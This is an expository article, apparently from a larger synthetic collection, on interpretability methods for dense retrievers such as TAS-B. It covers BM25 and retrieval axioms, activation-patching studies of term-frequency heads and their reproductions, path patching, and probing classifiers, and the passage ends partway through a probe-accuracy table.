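# Interpretability methods for dense retrievers: probing, sparse features and other alternatives to activation patching

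## How a dense retriever scores a passage, and what there is to explain

A dense retriever is a neural network for search. It turns the query and every passage in a collection into vectors of the same length, each a list of several hundred numbers, and ranks the passages by how well their vectors match the query's. Web search engines use dense retrievers to pick candidate results, and question-answering systems use them to fetch texts that may contain the answer. The numbers are unlabeled, so a person looking at the 768 numbers that a typical model assigns to a passage cannot tell which of them, if any, record its topic, length or repeated words. Interpretability research tries to find out what the vectors contain, which parts of that content affect the ranking, and how the network computes the vectors.

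### From a text to a vector

*Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff, 2024) uses the query "average snowfall nyc" and the passage "The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC" as its running example. The paper studies TAS-B, which Hofstätter, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Efficiently Teaching an Effective Dense Retriever with Balanced Topic Aware Sampling*. TAS-B is a small example of a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

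A tokenizer first splits the passage into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adds a special marker called CLS at the start and another marker at the end. Each token becomes a vector, and the vectors pass through six layers, each with twelve attention heads. For each position, a head computes weights over all the positions, takes the weighted average of their vectors, transforms it, and adds the result to that position's vector. Only the heads move information between tokens. A small feed-forward network in the same layer then processes each position separately and adds its output to the vector there.

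Because each component adds to the running vector at a position instead of replacing it, researchers call this vector the residual stream. Apart from some rescaling between layers, its final value is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the heads and feed-forward networks added, so it is natural to ask what each head contributed.

The last layer outputs one vector per token, and pooling turns these into the single vector the retriever needs for each passage. TAS-B keeps the vector at the start marker and discards the rest, so information about snowfall can affect the score only if attention heads have moved it to that position. Other retrievers average the vectors of all tokens.

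### Query and passage meet once

TAS-B sends the query through the same network on its own. The score is the dot product of the two results:

$$s(q,p)=\hat q\cdot\hat p=\sum_{j}\hat q_j\,\hat p_j$$

With three numbers per vector instead of 768, a query vector (2, 0, 1) and a passage vector (1, 3, 1) have a dot product of 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. The large middle entry of the passage vector adds nothing because the query vector has a zero there. Some retrievers instead use the cosine, which is the dot product after both vectors are scaled to length one.

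Nothing else connects the query and the passage. This design, the dual encoder, lets an operator compute and store all passage vectors in advance, so only the query has to go through the network at search time. Hofstätter and colleagues measured 64 milliseconds for a search over 8.8 million passages on one graphics card, including 8 milliseconds to encode the query.

A cross-encoder instead joins query and passage into a single input, so its attention heads can compare "snowfall" in the query with "snowfall" in the passage at every layer. A final linear layer then turns the start marker's vector into a score. Every passage must go through the network again for each new query, which, as Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021) point out in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*, does not scale to large collections. Cross-encoders therefore usually rerank a short list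 found by a faster method. Even then they are slow. Lin, Yang and Lin (2020), in *Distilling Dense Representations for Ranking using Tightly-Coupled Teachers*, list 3,500 milliseconds per query for one such reranking system, compared with 103 for their dual encoder.

The query and passage meet only in the final dot product, which limits what an explanation of a dense retriever can look like. A passage encoder cannot count query words because it does not see the query. At most, it can encode that "snowfall" occurs twice in the passage, in a form that a later query about snowfall will match. It also cannot look up how rare a word is in the collection, since it processes one text at a time, so any information about rarity has to come from its trained weights. The dot product itself is easy to explain. If a passage vector can be written as a sum of parts, *a* + *b*, then the score is exactly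 the query's dot product with *a* plus its dot product with *b*. A cross-encoder processes the query and passage together, so there is no point at which the passage's contribution is complete and separate.

Training does not settle what the network counts either. A common recipe is contrastive: given a query, a relevant passage *p*⁺ and a set of other passages *p*⁻, training lowers the loss

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau}+\sum_{p^-}e^{s(q,p^-)/\tau}}$$

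where τ is a constant that sharpens or softens the comparison. The loss falls when the relevant passage scores higher relative to the others, by whatever means. TAS-B learned instead to reproduce the score gaps between passages that slower teacher models had produced. In neither case does anyone tell the network to reward repeated or rare words.

### BM25, the formula used for comparison

Older search engines do have such rules, and they supply most of the hypotheses that researchers test on dense retrievers. The standard one is BM25, which Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2021) set out in their survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*:

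$$\text{BM25}=\sum_{w}\text{IDF}_w\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,f_w}{f_w+k_1 B}$$

$$\text{IDF}_w=\ln\frac{N-n_w+0.5}{n_w+0.5},\qquad B=1-b+b\,\frac{\ell}{\bar\ell}$$

The sum runs over the words *w* that the query and passage share. IDF is the inverse document frequency, where *N* is the number of passages in the collection and *n* is the number that contain *w*. The fraction after it depends on the term frequency (TF) *f*, the number of times *w* occurs in the passage. The factor *B* corrects for the passage's length ℓ relative to the average length ℓ̄. *k*₁ and *b* are tunable constants.

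Suppose a collection holds a million passages, of which 1,000 contain "snowfall" and 100,000 contain "average", and set *k*₁ = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75. The IDF is then 6.91 for "snowfall" and 2.20 for "average". In a passage of average length, one occurrence of each word gives a score of 6.91 + 2.20 = 9.11. A second "snowfall" adds 2.59 and a third adds 1.36, so each repetition adds less than the one before. In a passage twice the average length, one "snowfall" adds 4.90 instead of 6.91.

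A passage that mentions only "winter precipitation in Manhattan" scores zero. This is the vocabulary mismatch problem, and dense retrievers are appealing in large part because their vectors can match without shared words. But *SimLM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies in which dense retrievers missed exact word matches. It is therefore worth asking how much word matching survives inside a dense retriever, and in what form.

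Retrieval axioms are formal rules that a good ranking should obey, and they break BM25-like behaviour into single claims. The most common one in this field is TFC1, which Chen and colleagues take from earlier work by Fang and others. Under TFC1, for a one-word query and two passages of equal length, the passage with more occurrences of the word should score higher. BM25 satisfies this by construction, provided that fewer than half the passages contain the word (otherwise the IDF turns negative). For a dense retriever, one has to check by writing two passages that differ only in the number of occurrences and comparing their scores. Passing this test shows that the model behaves as if it tracked term frequency, but not what inside the model does the tracking.

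### Datasets and measures

Nearly all of this research uses MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with real questions from the Bing search engine. It has about 503,000 training queries and 6,980 development queries, and human assessors marked on average only one relevant passage for each. The usual measure is mean reciprocal rank, or MRR@10. A query scores 1/r if its first relevant passage is at rank r, and 0 if there is none in the top ten. MRR@10 is the average of these scores, which many papers multiply by 100. On that scale, Wang and colleagues report 18.5 for BM25, 34.0 for TAS-B, 41.1 for their own dual encoder and 43.7 for the cross-encoder used as its teacher.

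With one marked passage per query, a retriever loses credit whenever it puts an equally good but unmarked passage first. The TREC Deep Learning tracks, evaluations that the US standards institute NIST ran in 2019 and 2020 on the same passages, have the reverse profile: 43 and 54 queries, with more than 200 judged passages each, on a scale from 0 to 3. Graded judgments allow a finer measure, nDCG@10. Its core is the discounted gain of the first ten results,

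$$\text{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{2^{r_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where *rᵢ* is the grade of the passage at rank *i*. A passage of the top grade contributes 7 at rank one and 3.5 at rank three. Dividing by the value of the best possible ordering gives a number between 0 and 1.

Results on so few queries are noisy. Wang and colleagues found that changing the random seed in training could shift nDCG@10 on these sets by 1 to 2 percent. If altering part of a retriever lowers its nDCG@10 by half a point, that drop alone is weak evidence that the part mattered.

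### Presence, use and mechanism

"Does the retriever use term frequency?" runs together three questions that need different experiments.

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property, such as how often a word occurs in the passage, from the passage's vector. It tests whether the vector contains that information. However, a property can be present in the vector without affecting the score. In the three-number example above, the middle entry might record passage length perfectly, but if every query vector has a zero in that place, length has no effect on any ranking. Chen and colleagues make the same criticism of probing in general, that it finds correlations but leaves open whether the model uses the information when it computes a score.

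To learn whether the ranking depends on a property, an experimenter has to change the text or the vector and measure the effect on the scores. The axiom tests change the text. An experimenter can change the vector by removing or strengthening the part that carries the property. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, so the experimenter can change finer parts of it.

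Knowing that the score depends on a property does not reveal the mechanism, such as which heads in which layers detect that "snowfall" occurs twice and how that information reaches the pooled vector. Activation patching investigates the mechanism by copying an internal value from a run on one text into a run on another and measuring how far the score moves toward the first text's score. A full answer for one property would need all three kinds of evidence to agree, but researchers have only one or two for most properties.

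### The retrievers under study and the retrievers in use

Most interpretability work on dense retrievers uses one of five models from 2020 to 2022: TAS-B, TCT-ColBERT (Lin and colleagues), SimLM, Contriever (Izacard and colleagues), and E5 (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022, *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*). All five start from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, or from smaller relatives of it.

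| Retriever | Released | Starting network | Layers | Pooling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCT-ColBERT | October 2020 | BERT-base, 110 million parameters | 12 | average | dot product |
| TAS-B | April 2021 | DistilBERT, 66 million | 6 | start marker | dot product |
| Contriever | December 2021 | BERT-base | 12 | average | dot product |
| SimLM | July 2022 | BERT-base | 12 | start marker | cosine |
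| E5 | December 2022 | MiniLM, BERT-base or BERT-large, 33 to 335 million | 12 or 24 | average | cosine |

The five models were trained differently, so their vectors probably hold different information, and a result from one may not hold for the others. In SimLM's pre-training, a two-layer decoder must restore replaced words from the start marker's vector, which rewards the encoder for keeping the passage's wording in that vector. Contriever learned without human labels, by matching two random excerpts of the same document. Izacard and colleagues note that these excerpts often overlap, which encourages matching exact words, as BM25 does.

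Text-generating large language models have increasingly replaced BERT-style encoders as dense retrievers and now dominate the main benchmarks, according to Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*. In these models each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so a marker at the start would contain nothing of the passage. Developers instead add a marker at the end and use its vector, as Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers*. Many also put a written description of the task before the query.

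The models are far larger. Those that Shrestha and colleagues trained use between 1.2 and 8.2 billion parameters per token, and some of them send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. *Beyond the Final Embedding* (2026) reports vector widths of 1,024 to 4,096 for the Qwen retrievers and an input limit of 32,768 tokens, whereas TAS-B cut passages off at 200. Rankings have also improved. On 13 datasets from BEIR, a benchmark that covers many subjects, Shrestha and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has an average nDCG@10 of 62.4 on a 100-point scale. The largest E5 averages 51.3 on the same datasets, though the two models differ in training data as well as in network.

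Developers still release small encoders. Jina AI's *jina embeddings v5 text nano* (2026) builds on a recent BERT-style model, though at 239 million parameters it is more than three times the size of TAS-B. Methods that work on the finished vector carry over easily to the new retrievers, since the score is still a dot product or a cosine. Findings about particular heads carry over much less well. In TAS-B, the first "snowfall" in a passage can draw on the second. In a retriever built on a text-generating model, only the second can draw on the first unless the developers lift this restriction, so a circuit that registers repetition would have to work differently.

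## Swapping attention-head outputs: the causal findings used for comparison

Chen and colleagues looked for the attention heads in TAS-B that make the score rise when a query word occurs once more in the passage. They adapted activation patching, which other researchers had used on text-generating models, for instance to locate where a network stores facts. They named four of the model's 72 heads. This is among the most specific claims about how a dense retriever tracks term frequency, so if it holds up, it is the natural comparison for other methods.

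### Three runs and a ratio

The method starts from two passages that differ in a single respect. Take the query "average snowfall nyc" and the passage about 75 cm of snow a year. To make the perturbed passage, the experimenter adds the query word "snowfall" after the last sentence. To make the baseline passage, the experimenter adds a filler word, "a", in the same spot. The filler keeps the two passages equally long, as TFC1 demands. It also keeps every other word at the same position in both, so that each internal value in one run has a counterpart in the other. The retriever then encodes passages three times:

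1. In the baseline run it encodes the passage with the filler, and the experimenter records the score.
2. In the perturbed run it encodes the passage with the extra "snowfall". The experimenter records the score and stores the internal values, such as the output of every head at every position.
3. In the patched run it encodes the baseline passage again, but the experimenter overwrites one value, say the output of one head, with the value stored in the second run. The later layers compute their results from this mixture and produce a third score.

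The query vector stays the same throughout. Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, one of two papers that later repeated the experiment, write the measure as

$$\text{impact}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{perturbed}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Suppose the baseline passage scores 80, the perturbed passage 84 and the patched run 83. The impact is (83 − 80)/(84 − 80) = 0.75, so copying this one value restored three quarters of the gain from the extra word. An impact of 0 means that the copied value made no difference, and 1 means that it restored the whole gain. A value above 1 means that the patched score exceeded the perturbed score, and a negative value means that the copy lowered the score below the baseline. The experimenter repeats the patched run for each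 head and averages the impact over many pairs of passages.

Chen and colleagues always copy head outputs from the run on the passage they expect to score higher into the run on the other passage. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that restoring a value this way tests whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. Neither implies the other. If either of two heads can raise the score alone, restoring one raises it, but breaking one changes nothing because the other is still intact. If the score rises only when both heads respond, restoring one has no effect, while breaking one removes the rise. An experiment that only restores single heads can therefore miss heads that work only in combination.

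### Four heads in TAS-B

For each of roughly 6,800 MS MARCO development queries, Chen and colleagues retrieved the top 100 passages, added a query word to each, and measured how much the scores changed. They kept the 100 queries with the largest average change because they needed an effect to trace. For a question about the acceptance rate at Wellesley, for example, adding "Wellesley" to a passage changes its score noticeably, while adding "the" barely affects it.

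The first experiment patched the residual stream one position at a time at the start of each layer. In the early layers, the positions that mattered were the added copy of the query word and the occurrences already in the passage. In layers 4 and 5, the last two (counting from 0), the effect moved to the start marker, CLS. TAS-B's pooling makes a move to CLS unavoidable, but the experiment shows that it happens late and that until then the information is mostly at the repeated word.

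Patching a whole layer's attention output or feed-forward output at single positions revealed little. Patching individual heads across all positions was more informative. Heads 0.9 (layer 0, head 9), 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8 stood out, and restoring them recovered more than the full gain from the extra word.

The attention weights suggested that these heads have different functions. In heads 0.9 and 1.6, the added word attends mostly to other occurrences of the same word, so Chen and colleagues call them duplicate token heads. Heads 2.3 and 3.8 give duplicates little weight, and no single type of position accounts for most of their effect. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that the early heads write a repetition signal into the residual stream, and that the middle heads combine it with other information into a relevance signal spread over the whole passage. The experiments did not test whether the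 middle heads use what the early heads write.

Chen and colleagues also ablated the heads, either setting their outputs to zero or replacing them with the average over all passages for the query. Performance fell significantly both times. This supports the claim that the heads matter, and it tests whether the model needs them, which the restoring experiment does not. Ablation is less specific, though, because it removes everything a head does, including work unrelated to repeated words, whereas restoring a head transfers only what differs between two nearly identical passages.

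The effect of restoring the four heads also depended on the passage. It was large for the top 10 percent of passages for each query and almost zero for the bottom 10 percent. Heads that only counted words would respond in both groups. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads amplify signs of relevance that are already there, so the name "term frequency heads" is slightly misleading.

In a second version of the experiment, they replaced every occurrence of a query word with the filler, and this time no head stood out. They suggested that amplification might explain this too. Van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, found a different reason. The procedure had made only 1,837 replacements, in 1,029 passages, about a tenth of the set. The two passages were therefore identical in most of the pairs, so the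 formula divided by a score difference of zero or close to it. Van Marken and Petcu dropped the experiment as unreliable, and its failure to find heads is poor evidence about the model in either direction.

### What the 2025 reproductions found

Both reproductions come from the University of Amsterdam and share Petcu as an author, so they are not fully independent. Both confirm that the signal starts at the query word and ends at the start marker, but their findings about the attention heads differ.

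Van Marken and Petcu noticed that the original code put the filler in a different place from the one the paper described. This is a serious error for this method because the words between the two places end up at different positions in the two passages, so a copied value can land on the wrong word. With the filler in the right place, they still found heads 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3, but not 3.8. More of the effect now came from the added word itself and less from earlier occurrences. Savolainen and colleagues recovered all four heads, but they used a dataset supplied by the original team, so their filler may also have been misplaced.

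Adding the query word at the beginning of the passage instead of the end posed a harder problem for the original account, since TFC1 applies equally to both cases. Van Marken and Petcu again found an effect in the same three heads, but copying their outputs from the run with the extra word now lowered the score. In Savolainen and colleagues' version, most heads had effects close to zero, and three of the original four had the lowest values. Yet the added word still raised the score, and restoring the residual stream at its position still recovered most of the gain, so something other than a positive contribution from these heads must produce it. It seems safer to say that the heads respond to a repeated word near the end of a passage than that they count words.

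#### Diminishing returns

Van Marken and Petcu then tested a second axiom, TFC2, under which each further occurrence of a query word should raise the score by less than the one before, as it does in BM25. For each *K* from 1 to 10, they made the baseline by appending the word *K* times plus a filler, and the perturbed passage by appending the word *K* + 1 times.

The first finding, about behaviour, was that TAS-B quite often penalises repetition, rather than only rewarding it less and less. With *K* = 1, the passage with more occurrences scored lower in about 8 percent of the pairs, which violates TFC1. At *K* = 10 the share was 39 percent. TFC2 presupposes TFC1, so Van Marken and Petcu removed the violating pairs before patching. At the higher values of *K*, the remaining pairs are therefore a selected sample in which the model followed TFC1.

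Among these pairs, heads 1.0 and 1.9 had a strong negative effect and heads 1.6 and 0.9 a mostly positive one. In the top-ranked passages, the size of the effect rose logarithmically up to *K* = 5 (R² = 0.98 for the first two heads and 0.92 for the others). Van Marken and Petcu take this as a sign that the heads behave in line with TFC2. That inference is shaky because the curve has only a handful of points and the plotted impact is normalised by the gain from one more occurrence. If that gain shrinks as *K* grows, the ratio rises even when the head's own contribution stays constant. The result does identify heads that respond when a word is already frequent, including two that had not appeared in the first experiment, but it does not establish whether they produce the diminishing returns.

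#### Passage length and other languages

Savolainen and colleagues tested length with the axiom LNC1. If two passages contain each query word equally often, and one has an additional word that is not in the query, the longer passage should not score higher. Adding a single filler word or unrelated word did not lower TAS-B's scores consistently enough to trace the effect, so they doubled the length of each passage with repetitions of "guantanamo", which appears in none of their queries or passages. They compared the results with a baseline that had padding in the same positions.

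Patching the residual stream had an effect only at the start marker in the later layers. No small group of heads emerged. With the extra words at the end, almost every head had a mildly positive effect. With the extra words at the beginning, two heads stood out with positive effects and two with negative effects, but these were much weaker than the effects of the original four. The test is also confounded, because a passage that is half "guantanamo" differs from the original in subject as well as length.

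Savolainen and colleagues repeated the appended-word experiment in Spanish and Chinese using mMARCO, a multilingual version of MS MARCO. The results for positions resembled the English ones, but unlike in English, every head had a very small effect and none could be singled out. They suggest that TAS-B, which was pre-trained in English, never developed clear attention patterns for other languages. That is plausible, and it means the experiment cannot show whether a truly multilingual retriever would have heads that stand out.

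The four heads, or three of them, appear as strong positive contributors when a query word is appended to a highly ranked English passage. Savolainen and colleagues note that no other alteration they tried gave the same result.

### Chosen queries and artificial passages

*MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python package of the same name that most later work of this kind can build on. The package lets researchers alter passages, patch the residual stream, layer outputs or individual heads, and plot the results for both dual encoders and cross-encoders. Its demonstration used 1,000 texts from the TREC Deep Learning collections, balanced across relevance grades, instead of selecting queries by how strongly they reacted. The researchers added either a random query word or the query word with the highest IDF.

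In the dual encoder, no single head had a strong effect. The effects were spread across heads, and many early heads had a negative one. In the cross-encoder, several heads had consistent effects. Parry and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a dual encoder never compares the query's words with the passage's. But the dual-encoder result differs considerably from the four heads reported in the original experiment, which two of the co-authors here, Chen and Eickhoff, also worked on. The demonstration is brief and does not isolate the cause of the difference. The selection of queries is an obvious candidate. A word-repetition mechanism is easiest to see in the 100 queries most affected by an extra word, but results on those queries are weak evidence of how much it contributes to an ordinary search.

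The selection is partly a response to a weakness in the formula. Suppose the extra word lowers a score slightly, from 80 to 79.9, and a patch raises it to 80.3. The impact is 0.3 divided by −0.1, or −3, so a patch that raised the score by a trivial amount shows up as a large negative effect. Savolainen and colleagues ran into mixtures of positive and negative values of this kind whenever the model did not follow the axiom reliably. A later formula, which Polyakov, Chen and Eickhoff proposed in 2025, avoids the problem:

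$$\text{effect}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{low}}}{\sqrt{1+(s_{\text{high}}-s_{\text{low}})^2}}$$

The subscripts "low" and "high" refer to the lower- and higher-scoring passage of a pair. With this measure, the earlier example with scores of 80, 84 and 83 gives 0.73 instead of 0.75, so the result barely changes when the two passages' scores are far apart. When they differ by only 0.1, a shift of 0.3 gives 0.30 instead of 3. A measure like this reduces the need to discard queries that react weakly.

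Another concern is that the passages are unnatural. A stray "snowfall" after the final full stop is not normal English, and eleven in a row are unlike nearly anything in the training data. Chen and colleagues say that inserting the word in more natural surroundings made no significant difference in a qualitative check. That is reassuring for the single added word, though they leave a systematic comparison to future work.

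Work on language models shows that such choices can change the results. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". They altered the repeated name by either swapping in the other name or adding random noise to its vector, and patching picked out different sets of heads in the two cases. One head that helps the model by signalling that a name has occurred before appeared to harm it when they used noise, but not when they swapped names. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise pushed the network outside the range of inputs it can process normally. The TAS-B experiments alter the input less drastically, since they use real words. Still, the effect changes sign between appended and prepended words, which is a reason to ask which of the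 two better resembles what the heads do on ordinary text.

### Effects that pass through other heads

Even on the chosen passages, a head's measured impact can include the effects of other heads. If the four heads supplied separate shares of the gain, their impacts would add up to about 1, but Chen and colleagues describe each head as able to recover the full gain. When an experimenter restores head 0.9, the later heads process the changed residual stream and change their outputs too, so the impact of 0.9 includes whatever they add. The stored output of head 3.8 comes from a run in which 0.9 had already responded to the extra word, so restoring 3.8 also brings in some of 0.9's effect. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish a head that passes a signal on from one that amplifies a signal that would reach the output without it.

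Interactions complicate the numbers further. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two directions of patching measure different quantities. Suppose again that restoring a head in the baseline run raises the score from 80 to 83, an effect of 3. Now run the perturbed passage, which scores 84, with the head's baseline output, and let the result be 83.5. By this second measure the head is worth only 0.5. The difference between the two measures,

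$$84-83-83.5+80=-2.5$$

is the interaction between the head and the rest of the network. Here it is negative, which is what one would expect if other heads can fill in when this one fails. Such backup heads are known from language models, where they also make ablations understate how important a component normally is.

The size of the interaction depends on the texts and on the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of several language models by both measures. In GPT-2 small, on a grammar task where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.996. In the larger GPT-2 medium, on a task with more thorough changes, the correlation was only 0.15. The one-word changes used on TAS-B are similar to those in the grammar task. The interaction also disappears if everything after the head is linear.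 The dot product is linear for a fixed query, so only the layers between the head and the final vector can create the interaction. More of these layers follow head 0.9 than head 3.8, so the interaction could be larger there. None of the retriever studies patched the same pairs in both directions, so its size in these models is unknown.

Path patching can separate direct from indirect effects. The experimenter copies in a head's output but holds the other components along the way at their original values, so the change reaches only one chosen destination. *Pathway to Relevance* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) applied it to a cross-encoder, and *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) applied it to five dual encoders, including TAS-B. The latter study used 118 queries that do not call for either sex, such as "career opportunities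 nurse", with passages in male, female and neutral versions. The neutral versions tended to score highest, followed by the male and then the female ones.

In TAS-B, the heads with the strongest direct effect on the final vector were 5.3 and 5.11, both in the last layer. Heads 4.1, 4.5 and 4.10, in the layer before, contributed less. The same heads were responsible in the other two models built on DistilBERT, and the corresponding heads in the twelve-layer BERT-base model were 11.3 and 11.11. Since heads 3 and 11 of the last layer had the strongest effects in all four models, the retrievers may have inherited them from their common ancestor. In the fifth model, based on MiniLM, the effects were weaker and spread over more heads.

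These late heads seem to respond to query words as well as to gender. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff replaced the heads' outputs with their averages. This generally reduced the score gaps between versions, but not in some of the pairs with the widest gaps. In those pairs the neutral word also occurred in the query, as in "when is a partner too tall?", so the neutral passage had an extra word match. The heads also gave more weight to query words in relevant passages than in irrelevant ones. This last finding is correlational, since attention weights do not show what a head adds to the score.

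In the models that average all token vectors, the signal stayed at the gendered word through the last layer. The late move to the start marker that earlier work found in TAS-B therefore reflects that model's pooling, and it should not appear in Contriever or E5.

The two experiments identified different heads. The 2024 experiment placed the four heads in layers 0 to 3 and found nothing important in the last two layers, whereas the later one found the strongest direct effects in layer 5. Both results can be right if early heads detect the repetition and affect the score through many late heads, each contributing too little to show up when patched alone. But the experiments concern different properties, and the path patching traced the late heads back only as far as layer 4. None of these studies followed a repeated word from head 0.9 to the start marker, so the connection between the two sets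 of heads is still a guess.

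## Reading information out of the vectors with probes and vocabulary projections

Probes and vocabulary projections translate part of the vector that a network computes for a text into something a person can check, such as a number or a list of words. They work on ordinary text, whereas activation patching needs two texts that differ in one respect and is therefore limited to properties that an experimenter can change in isolation. Researchers can apply probes and projections to thousands of natural passages, and can use them to study properties that editing a passage can't change, such as the rarity of a word.

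### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers run many texts through the retriever and store the vectors from one layer. They label each text with the property in question, for example how often "snowfall" occurs in it. Then they train a small model to predict the label from the vector, while keeping the retriever's own weights frozen. The simplest probe is linear:

$$\hat z=w\cdot h+b$$

Here *h* is the stored vector, *w* holds one weight for each of its entries, and *b* is a constant. For a vector of 768 entries, the probe has only 769 parameters to learn. A non-linear probe adds one or more hidden layers between the vector and the output, and can detect more complicated patterns. Repeating the procedure at every layer of the network shows where the property is easiest to read. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), a survey, traces the first such experiments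 in search research to 2016 and 2018.

Researchers score the probe on texts that they kept out of its training. For categories they usually report accuracy. For numbers they often report R²:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum(z-\hat z)^2}{\sum(z-\bar z)^2}$$

Suppose three passages contain a word once, twice and three times, and the probe predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5. If the probe always guessed the average, they would add up to 2, so R² is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. An R² of 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average, and a negative value means it does worse.

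### What a high score can mean

A probe's score is hard to interpret without a comparison. In the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. The probe may have learned the task from its own training data and need little from the network except the identity of each word.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for how much a probe relies on memorization. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "snowfall" might always be tagged as an adverb. The vectors can identify the word but carry no information about its random tag, so a probe can only succeed by memorizing the tags. Hewitt and Liang call the probe's accuracy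 on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task its selectivity.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one large hidden layer reached 97.3 percent on the real tags but also 92.8 percent on the random ones. Its selectivity was only 4.5, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The control can also change which layer looks best, because linear probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate (96.6 percent) but more selective (31.4). This matters for studies of retrievers, which often compare layers by accuracy alone.

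Control tasks work well for properties of single words because the same words recur in training and test texts. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences, and passage vectors raise the same difficulty. For sentences and passages, a more practical control is to train the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Probes often do surprisingly well on such networks, so a probe's accuracy on the trained network is evidence of learning only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline.

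*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises a more basic objection. BERT's vectors cannot hold more information about a property than the sentence they came from, so a powerful enough probe may find almost anything that the text itself reveals. A good score from a simple probe does show that the property is easy to read from the vectors. This matters for dense retrievers because, for a fixed query, the dot product is also a linear function of the passage vector. If a linear probe can read a property, a query vector pointing in the right direction could pick it up too, but the probe doesn't show whether any real query vector points that way.

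Probes can also recover a property that doesn't help the model with its task. Belinkov describes an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which they trained models on data where every example had the same value of a linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' vectors.

### Word rarity in BERT and ColBERT

Any information a passage encoder has about a word's rarity must be stored in its weights. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2022) looked for this information in *Finding Inverse Document Frequency Information in BERT* by training linear probes to predict the IDF of each token in MS MARCO queries. They used pre-trained BERT and two versions trained for ranking as ColBERT, one with ordinary fine-tuning and one with a lighter method called prefix-tuning. Like a dense retriever and unlike a cross-encoder, ColBERT encodes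 the query and passage separately, but it compares them using one vector per token instead of a single passage vector.

On BERT's input vectors, before the first layer, the correlation between predicted and true IDF was about 0.97, compared with 0.036 for random vectors. Random vectors are an effective control because they identify words just as well, and a linear probe with 769 numbers can memorize little about a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. The result is not specific to BERT, since GloVe, a much simpler method that derives word vectors from word co-occurrence counts, reached 0.948. Choi and colleagues also computed the correlation within each query, where distinguishing "what", "is" and "the" from rarer words is enough to produce a fairly high correlation.

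The correlation fell with every layer. In pre-trained BERT, it dropped from 0.962 after the first layer to 0.802 after the twelfth. The fine-tuned ColBERT ended at 0.823 and the prefix-tuned one, which also ranked better, at 0.895. Choi and colleagues conclude that the layers can only lose IDF information and that training for ranking reduces the loss. A linear probe cannot fully establish this, because the later layers may store rarity in a less direct form. The smaller loss could also be a side effect of ranking training. If that training keeps each token's vector closer to the identity of its word, a probe can still read rarity from the vector, whether or not the model uses it for ranking.

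Choi and colleagues also compared IDF with the attention from the start marker to each query token in the last layer. In pre-trained BERT, no head had a correlation above 0.08. After fine-tuning, two heads reached 0.44 and 0.51, while most of the others gave even more weight to frequent tokens than before. Heads like these two write something close to an IDF-weighted average into the start marker's vector, so rarity could plausibly affect a retriever that pools there through them. They did not measure what such heads contribute to the score.

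Choi and colleagues added a training penalty meant to make IDF easier to read in the upper layers, but the ranking did not improve. They suggest that BERT may already hold enough IDF information, or that their methods were too simple. The result does not support the idea that making a property easier to read improves ranking.

### Plain BERT against DPR

Relevance is harder to probe. DPR (Dense Passage Retrieval), a dense retriever from 2020, has one BERT-base encoder for questions and another for passages. Reichman and Heck (2024), in *Dense Passage Retrieval*, asked what DPR's training adds to BERT. For every layer, they trained separate linear probes to pick the passage relevant to a question from a set that also contained one to four hard negatives, which are passages that look relevant but are not. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real queries with answers in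 Wikipedia.

| Passages to choose from | Chance | BERT, last layer | DPR, last layer | BERT, best layer | DPR, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
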